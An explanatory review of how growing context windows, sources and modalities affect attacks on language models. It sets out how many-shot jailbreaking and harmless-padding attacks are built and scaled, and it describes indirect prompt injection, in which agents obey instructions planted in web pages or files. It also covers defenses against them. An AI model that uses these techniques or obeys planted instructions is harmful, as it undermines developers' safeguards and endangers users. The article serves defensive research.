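# Do longer and richer inputs widen the attack surface of AI models faster than defenses can cover it?

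## What fills a context window, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine such a model with other software. The model's context window limits how much input it can take into account while it answers. Developers have enlarged that window from a few thousand units of text in early 2023 to a million or more in late 2026. Over the same period, they have connected their models to search engines, file stores, email and web browsers. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can insert something that influences it, and a longer and more varied input has more such points. Whether defenders can keep up is harder to say, and depends on what fills the window and who put it there.

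### Tokens and the window

Context windows are measured in tokens. A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rough equivalence of four characters to a token, and 60 to 80 English words to 100 tokens. Models also convert pictures, sound and video into tokens. Six minutes of video takes more than 100,000, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024).

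The context window is the largest amount of input, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. The model's answer and any reasoning it writes out beforehand must also fit in the window.

In a plain chatbot, the context window begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the user usually never sees. The user's message follows. With each new message, the software resends the whole conversation, so the input grows at every exchange. If the user pastes in a contract or attaches a photograph, it stays in the input for later exchanges too.

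Many businesses want answers drawn from their own documents, so they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for each query and places the best-matching passages in the window beside the question. Google's *Long context* attributes the technique's popularity partly to small windows, and suggests that developers with a large one can often provide all the relevant material at the start. Doing so removes the selection step, which used to keep most of the collection away from the model.

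An agent fills its window faster because the software runs the model in a loop and lets it call tools that search the web, open files or run commands. Descriptions of the tools occupy part of the window before any work begins, and each result is added as further input. Late in a long task, most of what the model is reading may be text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. An agent can also read more in total than the window holds. Anthropic offers developers a service that replaces the earlier parts of a conversation with a summary when space runs short.

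### One sequence, no enforced boundary

The software joins the system prompt, the user's words, the fetched documents and the tool results into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each begins. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) explains that in a standard model, a word gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document the model is supposed to summarize. The model has to infer the difference from the markers or from sentences in the prompt that describe what follows.

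Programmers long ago dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data. *ASIDE* proposes something close to one, in which the model rotates the embeddings of all data tokens so that a word has a different numerical form as data than as an instruction. Developers could add this to an existing model without repeating its initial training.

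The paper also cites an earlier study in which no tested model reliably separated instructions from data. Rewording the prompt, optimizing it automatically and training the model further on examples all failed to solve the problem. Those models are several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models confuse the two. But a marker or a warning sentence is still only more tokens, and its effect depends on what the model has learned to do with it.

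### How large the windows have become

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the standard model for developers, had a context window of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. According to Google, windows then grew to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and reached a million with its own Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. At that point, Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?* still described the feature as experimental. By June, Google had opened a two-million-token window to all developers, which 9to5Google reported was enough for two hours of video, 22 hours of audio or 1.4 million words.

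Other companies followed more slowly. *Understanding the context window*, an older edition of Anthropic's guide, gives the standard window as 200,000 tokens. In August 2025 Anthropic began offering its larger customers a million tokens on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at a higher price for long prompts, according to the programmer Willison's blog (2025). Anthropic later dropped the surcharge and the access restriction for newer models. Its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* also announced an increase in the number of images or PDF pages allowed in a single request, from 100 to 600.

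A million tokens is now the usual figure among leading models:

- The specification in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which input can take up at most 922,000. The two newest models in OpenAI's *Compare models* have windows of the same size.
- Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon have a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, which input and output share, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026.
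- The Chinese developer MiniMax released its M4 model in December with a million-token window, as reported in TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).
- Elon Musk's xAI has stayed lower with one recent model. The window in xAI's *grok-4.6* is 500,000 tokens.

Two less prominent models go well beyond this. The startup Subquadratic launched one with a four-million-token window on December 2, described in its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The model described in Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-long* has the largest window any of these companies offers, at ten million tokens, or about 15,000 document pages. Direct requests are limited to one million tokens, and Alibaba recommends submitting anything longer as files. Alibaba charges half a yuan per million tokens, so filling the window costs five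 yuan, less than a dollar. Filling GPT-6 Astra's costs about $18, since OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

Google's context window has shrunk from two million tokens in mid-2024 to just over one million in these Gemini 4 models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has exceeded two million, so the longest window at these three companies has not grown since then. But long windows have become more common. A million tokens used to be an experiment or a paid extra, and is now the default on most models that people build agents with.

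The length a model handles well is often shorter than the length in its specification. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot". Google reports accuracy of up to 99% when a model has to find one fact in a long input, and lower, widely varying accuracy when it has to find several. The size of the shortfall is hard to establish because so many of the published figures come from companies selling the models. On MRCR v2, a test of finding several pieces of information in a long text, Anthropic reported 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called it the best result among frontier models at the length tested. A few months later, in *Introducing SubQ*, Subquadratic's chief executive, Dangel (2026), gave the next version, Opus 4.7, a score of 32.2 on the same test and asserted that rival models break down well before a million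 tokens. The two companies may have run the test with different settings, so the two Claude scores may not be comparable. The version of Dangel's own product on sale also fell short of the research version, with a one-million-token window and a score of 65.9, compared with up to 12 million tokens and a score of 83.

A model that loses track of things in a long input may overlook text that an attacker planted there, but it may also lose track of the developer's instruction to ignore such text.

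### Two attackers and one score

Two kinds of people may want to exploit this arrangement, and the first is the user. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The user controls most of the window, sees every answer, and can keep rewording the request until the provider closes the account.

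In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker may never talk to the model, and instead hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, a calendar invitation or a comment in a code file. The planted text may contain nothing objectionable in itself. An instruction to forward the latest invoice to a certain address, for example, would be proper if the user had typed it. Because the only problem is the instruction's source, a filter that looks for forbidden subjects will let it through.

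A user attacking the model can fill a longer context window with whatever seems likely to work. A third party benefits only if the model uses the extra space to read more material from strangers. The third party must still get the planted text in front of the model, and often doesn't learn the result.

Researchers score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal under a stated test. The number of attempts the test allows matters as much as the rate, because a low rate per attempt can still make success likely over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and a hundred attempts, that is about 63%. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because real attempts are rarely independent. A model that refuses one wording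 tends to refuse similar ones. The formula applies to a third party who poisons a web page as well as to a persistent user, because a hundred agents may visit the same page.

It also matters whether the attacker knew about the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defense to design or adjust the attack. Many evaluations instead replay a fixed list of known attacks, which tests whether a defense stops attacks its designers could already have seen. A low success rate against adaptive attackers is much better evidence that a defense works, though the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort the testers put into the attacks.

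### Three kinds of growth, and the claim

Inputs have grown in length, which is what people usually mean by growing context capacity, and in two other respects, one of which is the number of sources. The three need not grow together. Google estimates that eight average English novels fill a million tokens. That input is very long, but it has perhaps eight authors, and the user picked them all. An agent that opens forty web pages to find a hotel might use a tenth of the space but bring in text from forty strangers, plus the people who wrote the reviews. More people are therefore in a position to plant an attack in the agent's input, even though it is shorter.

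The last kind of growth is in modalities, the kinds of input a model accepts. GPT-6 Astra takes text and images, and Gemini takes audio and video as well. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Neon also accepts Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, including those returned by tool calls. A check that works on typed text may miss the same words in a photograph or a recording. No context window at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic is longer than the one Google offered in mid-2024, so much of the new exposure may come from sources and modalities.

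The claim to be tested starts from the old observation in computer security that an attacker needs only one opening. A poisoned page takes the same effort to write whether the model reads it alone or among a thousand others. The defender, on this view, has to cover every combination of inputs, because pieces that look harmless separately may do harm together, as when an image holds half of an instruction and a document holds the other half. Ten sources form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groupings of one or more, while twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million groupings. If defenders really have to check every grouping, their work roughly doubles with each added source while the attacker's stays the same, so each addition to the input favors the attacker further.

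Either half of this could be false. Attackers may need more effort as inputs grow, if the other content in the window weakens the effect of planted text. And defenders may not need to check the combinations one by one. To find out, researchers have to measure three quantities at several input sizes, where size can mean tokens, sources or modalities. Attack effort is what the attacker must supply for a given chance of success, measured in tokens, planted documents or repeated attempts. Defense burden includes computing time, delay, the harmless requests that a filter blocks and the tasks that a restricted agent can no longer do. Residual success is the attack success rate with the defense switched on. The last two should be considered together, because a defender can always keep the burden steady by letting more attacks through. A measurement at a single input size doesn't show the trend,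 because an attack that works nine times in ten on a short prompt may do better, worse or the same on a long one.

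## Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills a long context window with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then adds the question they want answered. Each invented exchange is called a shot. With enough shots, many models continue the pattern and answer the last question too. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how the attack's success depends on the number of shots. Researchers already knew of a version with a handful of examples, which standard safety training handled well enough. The long version became possible only when context windows grew, so it gives a fairly direct measure of how much length alone helps an attacker.

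### Building the prompt

Anil and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which its developer had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to write hundreds of harmful answers. Anyone can download similar models. The team shuffled the question-answer pairs, laid them out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered and sent it all as a single request. In this form the attack needs the programming interface that companies sell to developers, because chat websites don't let users insert replies the assistant never gave. But users of those websites can still type an imitation conversation with other labels into one ordinary message. Variants that swapped the two speakers' labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer" worked at least as well as the standard version.

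The prompt is also cheap to send. A 70,000-token prompt, about the longest in the study, costs 70 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million tokens.

### Success rises with the number of shots

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. One set of questions consisted of requests that violate AI companies' usage policies, in four categories. Another used yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and a third used harmless questions, with the aim of getting the model to answer with insults. For the policy-violating requests, the share of harmful answers rose as follows:

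| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the attack fails completely at 5 shots and succeeds consistently at 256. This summary fits some tests better than others. On the personality questions, the rate of harmful answers came close to 100% beyond 128 shots, and the rate of insults passed 90% at 256. But the rate of insults had passed 50% at about 8 shots, and at 205 shots the attack still failed on policy-violating requests between a quarter and three-fifths of the time. Its success rate on those requests was still rising in the longest prompts, at nearly 70,000 tokens, so the experiment did not reach the point where extra shots stop helping.

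The attack also worked on models other than Claude. About 128 shots were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions, and *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same general trend in Italian. Part of the team separately tested the attack on HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, where 128 shots succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases. The best method the benchmark's makers had tried on that model succeeded in 2%.

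An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon usually has no such instructions to offer as examples, so Anil and colleagues tested examples on other subjects. For a question about deception, the attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, but it worked as well as with matching examples when they came from every category except deception. In most other categories the mismatch reduced success, though success still rose with the number of shots. Variety among the examples evidently matters, and a sufficiently long and varied prompt might work for almost any request. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that on some models the examples need not even be harmful.

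Combining the attack with another jailbreak can shorten the prompt it needs. One older trick dictates a compliant opening for the model's answer, and adding it to every example raised the attack's success rate at all prompt lengths. Another method uses a computer search to find a string of characters that weakens refusals. It helped greatly with no examples but much less with many. The team suspects that the string's effect depends on its position in the prompt.

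### The power law

To describe the trend, Anil and colleagues looked at the probability the model gives to a harmful answer, whether or not it would actually produce one. The average over many questions followed this formula:

average of −log P(harmful answer, given n shots) = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, and n is the number of shots. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks, so a lower value on the left side means a stronger attack. C sets the height at which the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how fast additional shots lower the value. As the attacker adds shots, the value approaches K but never falls below it. If K is zero, the value after one shot is C, and the curve is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes.

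The measure can detect a change even while the model is still refusing every time, which a count of successes can't do. But it follows only one wording of the harmful answer, and a model can comply using different words, so the measure tracks the attack's strength but isn't a success rate.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so each added shot had more effect and fewer shots were needed. This may not hold for every task. For an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent for all sizes fitted the data well on two tests of factual accuracy and arithmetic.

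### Why examples have this effect

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, a capable model shown a few English words with their French translations can translate the next word. Anil and colleagues measured this ability on six sets of harmless questions about logic, trivia and common sense, and found that it also followed power laws. They concluded that the attack probably uses the same mechanism.

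They also worked out a simplified case in which a power law must appear. In this case, one component of the model summarizes each example and passes on the average of the summaries. The variance of an average of n random draws is proportional to 1/n. The expected success rate then approaches its limit with a gap that also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not test whether real models work this way, leaving that for later research. If real models do, a developer who weakens the mechanism to stop the attack may also weaken an ability that customers want.

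Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied the attack in two small open models. They placed more and more shots before one fixed harmful question and tracked the model's internal representation of the input. With one shot, the representation lay among those of harmful questions, which the model refuses. It moved a little further from these with each increase, and by 16 shots it lay among those of harmless questions. The team interprets the shots as a temporary form of fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adjust a finished model. Their mathematical argument for this is an approximation that holds only for small changes.

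### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gave a theoretical reason to expect similar results a year before the experiments on Claude. It treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The ill-behaved source has weight w before any prompt, and safety training makes w small. (The paper calls this weight α, but it is unrelated to the exponent above.)

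Now suppose the prompt consists of sentences typical of the ill-behaved source. Each one is evidence, in the sense of Bayes' rule, that the text comes from that source, and it raises the logarithm of the odds by at least some amount β on average. The log-odds start near −log(1/w), so after about log(1/w)/β sentences the ill-behaved source takes over. The theorem makes this exact. Behavior has a score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good, and the ill-behaved source has an expected score of γ or lower, where γ is negative. For any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

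(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The result depends on three assumptions. The weight w must be greater than zero, which means that training has made the behavior rare without removing it. The two sources must remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence adds evidence however long the prompt already is. And the ill-behaved source must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt. If these assumptions hold and the window is long enough to hold the prompt, then for any behavior the model is capable of, some prompt can bring it out. The theorem concerns the model's tendencies, though, and such a prompt does not supply knowledge the model lacks.

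Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 from experiments on Meta's Llama models. With values of 24 and 10, and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of three sentences, even though w is then about 1 in 26 billion. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. A developer can also generate many answers and keep the best-behaved one, but the extra prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Generating a thousand answers for every request also adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

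The estimates are rough. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so the team used a copy it had fine-tuned to behave badly. The team also tested behaviors milder than weapon-making, such as disagreeableness. In the case they studied most closely, the model began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the prediction.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the same idea on the attack. They derived a formula for in-context learning from Bayes' rule and fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the initial weight of harmful behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. On real models the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as the power law, so the results do not show which is right. Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models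 literally follow Bayes' rule.

### Training raises C

Anil and colleagues tested which parts of the power law a developer can change. They first examined ordinary safety training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it receives rewards for them. Both raised C, making a harmful answer less likely at the start, but neither reduced α.

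The team then trained models against the attack, pairing prompts of up to ten shots with a harmless answer, and tested the supervised version on prompts of up to 30 shots. C rose again, but after about a billion tokens of this training, harmful examples still raised the probability of a harmful answer about as fast as before. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave the same result, and K did not change significantly in either case. Anthropic's blog post on the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes fine-tuning as delaying the jailbreak.

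The length of the delay depends on α. Suppose K is zero and the attack works once the average falls to some level T. The number of shots needed is then (C/T)^(1/α). With an illustrative α of 0.3, doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. This seems to favor the defender, who does the training once, while the attacker needs a prompt ten times as long.

A longer window takes some of that advantage away. The growth from about 4,000 tokens to a million let an attacker fit in 250 times as many shots of the same length. To keep the attack out, C had to rise by a factor of 250^0.3, or about 5.2. Other values of α give very different results:

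| α | Increase in shots needed when C doubles | Increase in C needed for a window 250 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 250-fold |

Even a 5.2-fold rise in C is larger than it sounds, because C is a logarithm. Raising C from 5 to 26, for example, cuts the probability of the harmful answer after one shot from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 200 billion. That may take much more than five times as much training.

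With α at 0.3, the required C doubles with every tenfold increase in the window. This growth is slow but has no upper limit as long as α and K stay the same. If α fell to zero, extra examples would stop helping the attacker. Raising K would also work, since a K of 4.6 would keep the typical probability of the harmful answer below about 1% at any length. Otherwise the developer has to keep raising C, restrict the window or rely on another defense.

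Attackers can also lower C again. If a second jailbreak halves it, the number of shots needed falls to a tenth. The problem is worse in larger models if their exponents are larger, as they were in the Claude 2.0 family. However, the longest context windows at the largest companies have stopped growing, and defenses would need to raise C by only 23% to offset an increase from one million tokens to two million.

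The theorem is less reassuring than the power law. For a fixed margin, the sufficient prompt length grows roughly in proportion to log(1/w), as it would with an exponent of 1. To offset a window 250 times larger, log(1/w) would have to be about 250 times higher. But the theorem describes prompts sampled for the purpose from the ill-behaved source, while the power law describes one kind of attack, measured up to a few hundred shots. The slow growth in the power law may be specific to that attack rather than true of long prompts in general.

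### Can training make extra examples useless?

To counter many-shot jailbreaking, Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3.1 models on safe answers that follow unsafe examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this effectively neutralized even 256-shot attacks. But Arora and colleagues found the small Llama 3.1 8B model still vulnerable, and Chen and colleagues measured a 63.5% attack success rate on it, at either 32 or 64 shots (their table and text disagree). Meta's test ended with a request unrelated to the earlier exchanges, which may have made it easier to pass. The training may also have worked better on the larger models.

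In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had more success with the same small model. Before the new training, 48 examples of an insulting assistant made nearly every answer inappropriate, and almost half the answers to one set of harmful requests were inappropriate. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that end with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Afterwards, between 96% and 100% of its answers to the longest attacks were appropriate.

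More importantly, the slope changed. On three of the four test sets, extra shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely, which contradicts the 2024 finding that training changes C alone. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the fake speaker labels in half of their training attacks. A company hosting a model can delete the real labels from a user's text, so attackers have to invent substitutes, and the model learned to resist those too.

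Length may be another reason. Their training attacks ran to 49 shots or more and their tests stopped at 48, so the model was never tested on an attack longer than those it had trained on. The 2024 study trained on ten shots and tested on 30. If training works only up to the lengths it includes, developers will need longer and more expensive training examples whenever the window grows. On the fourth test set, the slope fell but did not reach zero. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work again there at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the window they used but only about 3% of a million-token window.

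The treatment did little damage to other abilities. The model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before. This weakens the argument that developers can't stop the attack without harming in-context learning, although one small model is limited evidence. However, AI judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations, by 53% to about 20%.

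Newer and larger models are harder to break with many-shot jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues reported that, with no added defense, 256-shot attacks succeeded in 10.7% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Claude 2.0 had given harmful answers to 39% to 73% of the policy-violating requests at 205 shots, though the questions were different. Success still rose with the number of shots on both newer models, as the power law would predict if training had raised C and left α above zero. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

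### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Developers can also add text to a user's prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested this defense against attacks of up to 205 shots. Putting 20 examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions before the prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting a warning about possible trickery before the prompt and a short reminder after it reduced the rate to 2%. The main text reports these results for the deception category, but the appendix describes a test across all categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% starting rate is closer to the four-category average at 205 shots (59%) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

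The company's blog post reports the same drop, from 61% to 2%, but attributes it to "classification and modification of the prompt". The method in the paper only adds warnings, without first classifying the prompt as suspicious. Classification would take more compute, because a classifier has to read the whole input, whereas a fixed warning can be added without reading it. Classifiers can also work against this attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), many-shot prompts never succeeded against the guard model, a separate model that checks inputs, until the testers added text aimed at the guard.

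The position of the added text seems to explain why one version worked so much better. Chen and colleagues placed a single harmful question, paired with a refusal, at different points in 32-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 58% with the pair at the start, to 42.5% with it in the middle, and to 4.2% with it after the user's real question. Text at the start has to offset everything the attacker writes after it, while text at the end follows the attacker's text however long the prompt is. The theorem is consistent with this, since when protective text comes first, the prompt length needed to guarantee misbehavior grows only in proportion to the length of that text.

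That makes the overhead nearly independent of length. The added refusal took about 0.05 seconds per request, and the attack success rate stayed at or below about 4% on four models as attacks grew from 32 to 256 shots. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by less than one point, and refusals of innocent requests rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. If these results hold at greater lengths, the defender doesn't have to keep raising C as the context window grows.

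That is uncertain because a million-token window can hold more than 3,000 shots at roughly 300 tokens each, over ten times as many as either study tested against added text. Both studies also used existing attacks, but an attacker who knew about the final reminder or refusal could write the earlier examples to counteract it.

A model can also spend more computing time reasoning before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this defense on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models arithmetic problems along with many-shot text meant to produce a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem. The attack generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had no special training against it. Unlike training, this defense requires extra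 computation for every request. Arithmetic is also an unusually clear case, because each problem has one right answer. The team used a different attack to seek help with real misuse. That attack often produced wordings that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop those.

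## Harmless padding and long conversations

Harmless text gives a filter much less to detect than the examples of bad behavior that fill the context window in many-shot jailbreaking. If length alone weakens refusals, an attacker can hide a request in ordinary prose, and a well-meaning user can weaken the safeguards by pasting in a long report or chatting for hours. Researchers have tested this with padding, which is text that only makes the input longer, and with conversations of dozens of exchanges. Padding greatly weakened refusals in some small models from 2024. Several leading models from late 2025 still refused openly stated requests in inputs of 64,000 tokens, but refused less often when they had to piece the request together themselves.

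### Does the padding have to mean anything?

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* makes the strongest case that content is unimportant. The team tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 harmful questions that models had refused when asked directly. Each prompt opened with an instruction and ended with one of the questions. In between, the team put harmful question-answer pairs, harmless pairs, a single pair repeated hundreds of times, ordinary prose or "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. GPT-4o judged whether the model had complied.

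On the Llama models, harmless pairs worked better than harmful ones at every length. Mock Latin was about as effective as harmful pairs and sometimes more so, and repeating one pair was consistently more effective. When the team filled the window with 128 long pairs, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, success depended mainly on the number of tokens and little on the number of pairs.

This conflicts with the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, which relates success to the number of shots. In the experiments on Claude 2.0, every added shot also lengthened the prompt, so the law could partly reflect length. But content clearly mattered too, since examples only about discrimination did not produce answers about deception.

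In most runs behind the newer result, an instruction at the top of the prompt told the model to play a malicious role. With a plain instruction, the models mostly resisted until the input was close to its maximum length. Even with the malicious instruction, success did not rise steadily with length. When the padding was question-answer pairs, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near 128,000. A thousand tokens is a short prompt, so great length can't explain the early peak. The malicious instruction probably accounts for much of the attack's success.

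Training seems to have affected which padding succeeds. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful pairs than to harmless ones, as one would expect. Afterwards, it was more vulnerable to harmless pairs. Meta had trained these models to give safe answers after unsafe examples, which may have protected them against harmful pairs without helping against anything else. The team did not test this explanation. If it is right, an attacker can get around training against one kind of padding by using another.

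Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that the subject of the padding does matter. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench and had a model write textbook-style passages on the same subjects, without the answers. Each prompt began with the request, followed by the passages. The table compares the attack success rates without padding, with padding and with the team's version of many-shot jailbreaking.

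| Model | No padding | Relevant padding | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Padding more than doubled the success rate on Llama, but added only six percentage points on Gemini and nothing on Mistral. The many-shot column is a weak comparison because that attack did far worse on Mistral than a direct request, which suggests that it was poorly suited to the model.

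When Shah and colleagues replaced the relevant passages with unrelated web page code, the effect on Llama 3.1 8B was much smaller. Mock Latin had worked well on models in the same family, but those attacks put a malicious instruction before it. Both results would make sense if irrelevant padding helps an attack that already uses another technique, while a bare request needs text on its own subject. In newer models, *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that background material on the subject of a request weakened refusals more than material on other subjects, and that longer material led to more harmful answers.

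Harmless padding makes the input longer and also dilutes the harmful part, which becomes a smaller share of the whole. In tests of guard models, *LongGuard* (2026) separates the two effects by filling the whole input with copies of the harmful text, so that length grows without dilution. The padding experiments on chat models have no such control, so the effects they attribute to length may be partly due to dilution.

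### The position of the request

Shah and colleagues also moved the request around within 20,000 tokens of padding. Attacks succeeded most often when the request was at the beginning. On Llama, the success rate fell steadily as the request moved toward the end. On Qwen, it was lowest when the request was a quarter to halfway through, but refusals were also rarest there. Qwen seems to have missed the request, so it neither refused nor complied.

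Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle" when it appears in ordinary tasks. Many models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between. This bias can explain why a request in the middle fails, but not why one at the beginning succeeds more often than one at the end, because the model can find both.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from safety training, where a request usually appears just before the refusal. A request at the end of a long prompt is still right before the answer, but one at the beginning is 20,000 tokens away, an arrangement that may have been rare in training. They also suggest that relevant passages draw the model's attention away from the request. They did not test either idea, but the first fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a sample refusal worked far better against many-shot attacks when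 it came after the user's question than at the start of the prompt.

Software that handles long documents could always place the user's request after the document, which takes almost no extra work at any length. Shah and colleagues recommend this, and in a test of a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o, harmful requests succeeded less often at the end of the agent's prompt than at the beginning. But the software has to know which part is the request, and a user who types the request and the padding into one message can still choose their order.

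### Padding compared with repeated attempts

An attacker with a limited budget can send one long prompt or many short ones. Shah and colleagues compared the two by counting the tokens the target model has to read. They assumed 100 tokens for the request itself. With a budget of B tokens and padding of length L, the number of attempts is

N = B / (100 + L)

They ran each request 100 times to estimate its probability of success, p, calculated the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averaged the results over all requests. Longer padding can raise p but always lowers N.

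With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best choice was about 1,000 tokens of padding, which allows nine attempts, compared with 100 for the bare request. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was about 10,000 tokens of padding, which allows five attempts instead of 500. A few padded attempts can work better than many bare ones because the requests differ. If the model refuses a certain bare request every time, p is zero and repeating the request doesn't help, but padding does if it raises p above zero.

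The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the padding. Shah and colleagues describe this as a one-time job for a small, cheap model, although their method requires new passages for each request. The omission makes little financial difference, since the larger budget comes to 50 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price. A more serious limit is that padding doesn't work on every model. On a model like Mistral, where it did not raise the success rate, an attacker gets more from repeating the bare request, a method known as best-of-N sampling.

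### When the model also loses the ability to help

A jailbreak succeeds only if the model agrees to help and completes the task. The success rate is therefore the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, multiplied by the share of those it completes. Padding made Mistral refuse less often but also made it worse at completing the task, so the jailbreak success rate stayed roughly the same.

The second effect can be much larger in agents, which have to carry out several steps. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools, along with harmless versions of the tasks. To keep difficulty from obscuring the effect of length, they used the easiest version, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding in most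 runs. The main results, with random tokens placed after the task, were these:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the length limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

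The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes the rate as halved, which would leave about 40%. Although the model has a two-million-token window, it lost most of its ability between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it failed even the harmless tasks. Either drop in refusals would be a serious loss of safety if the agent could still do the work.

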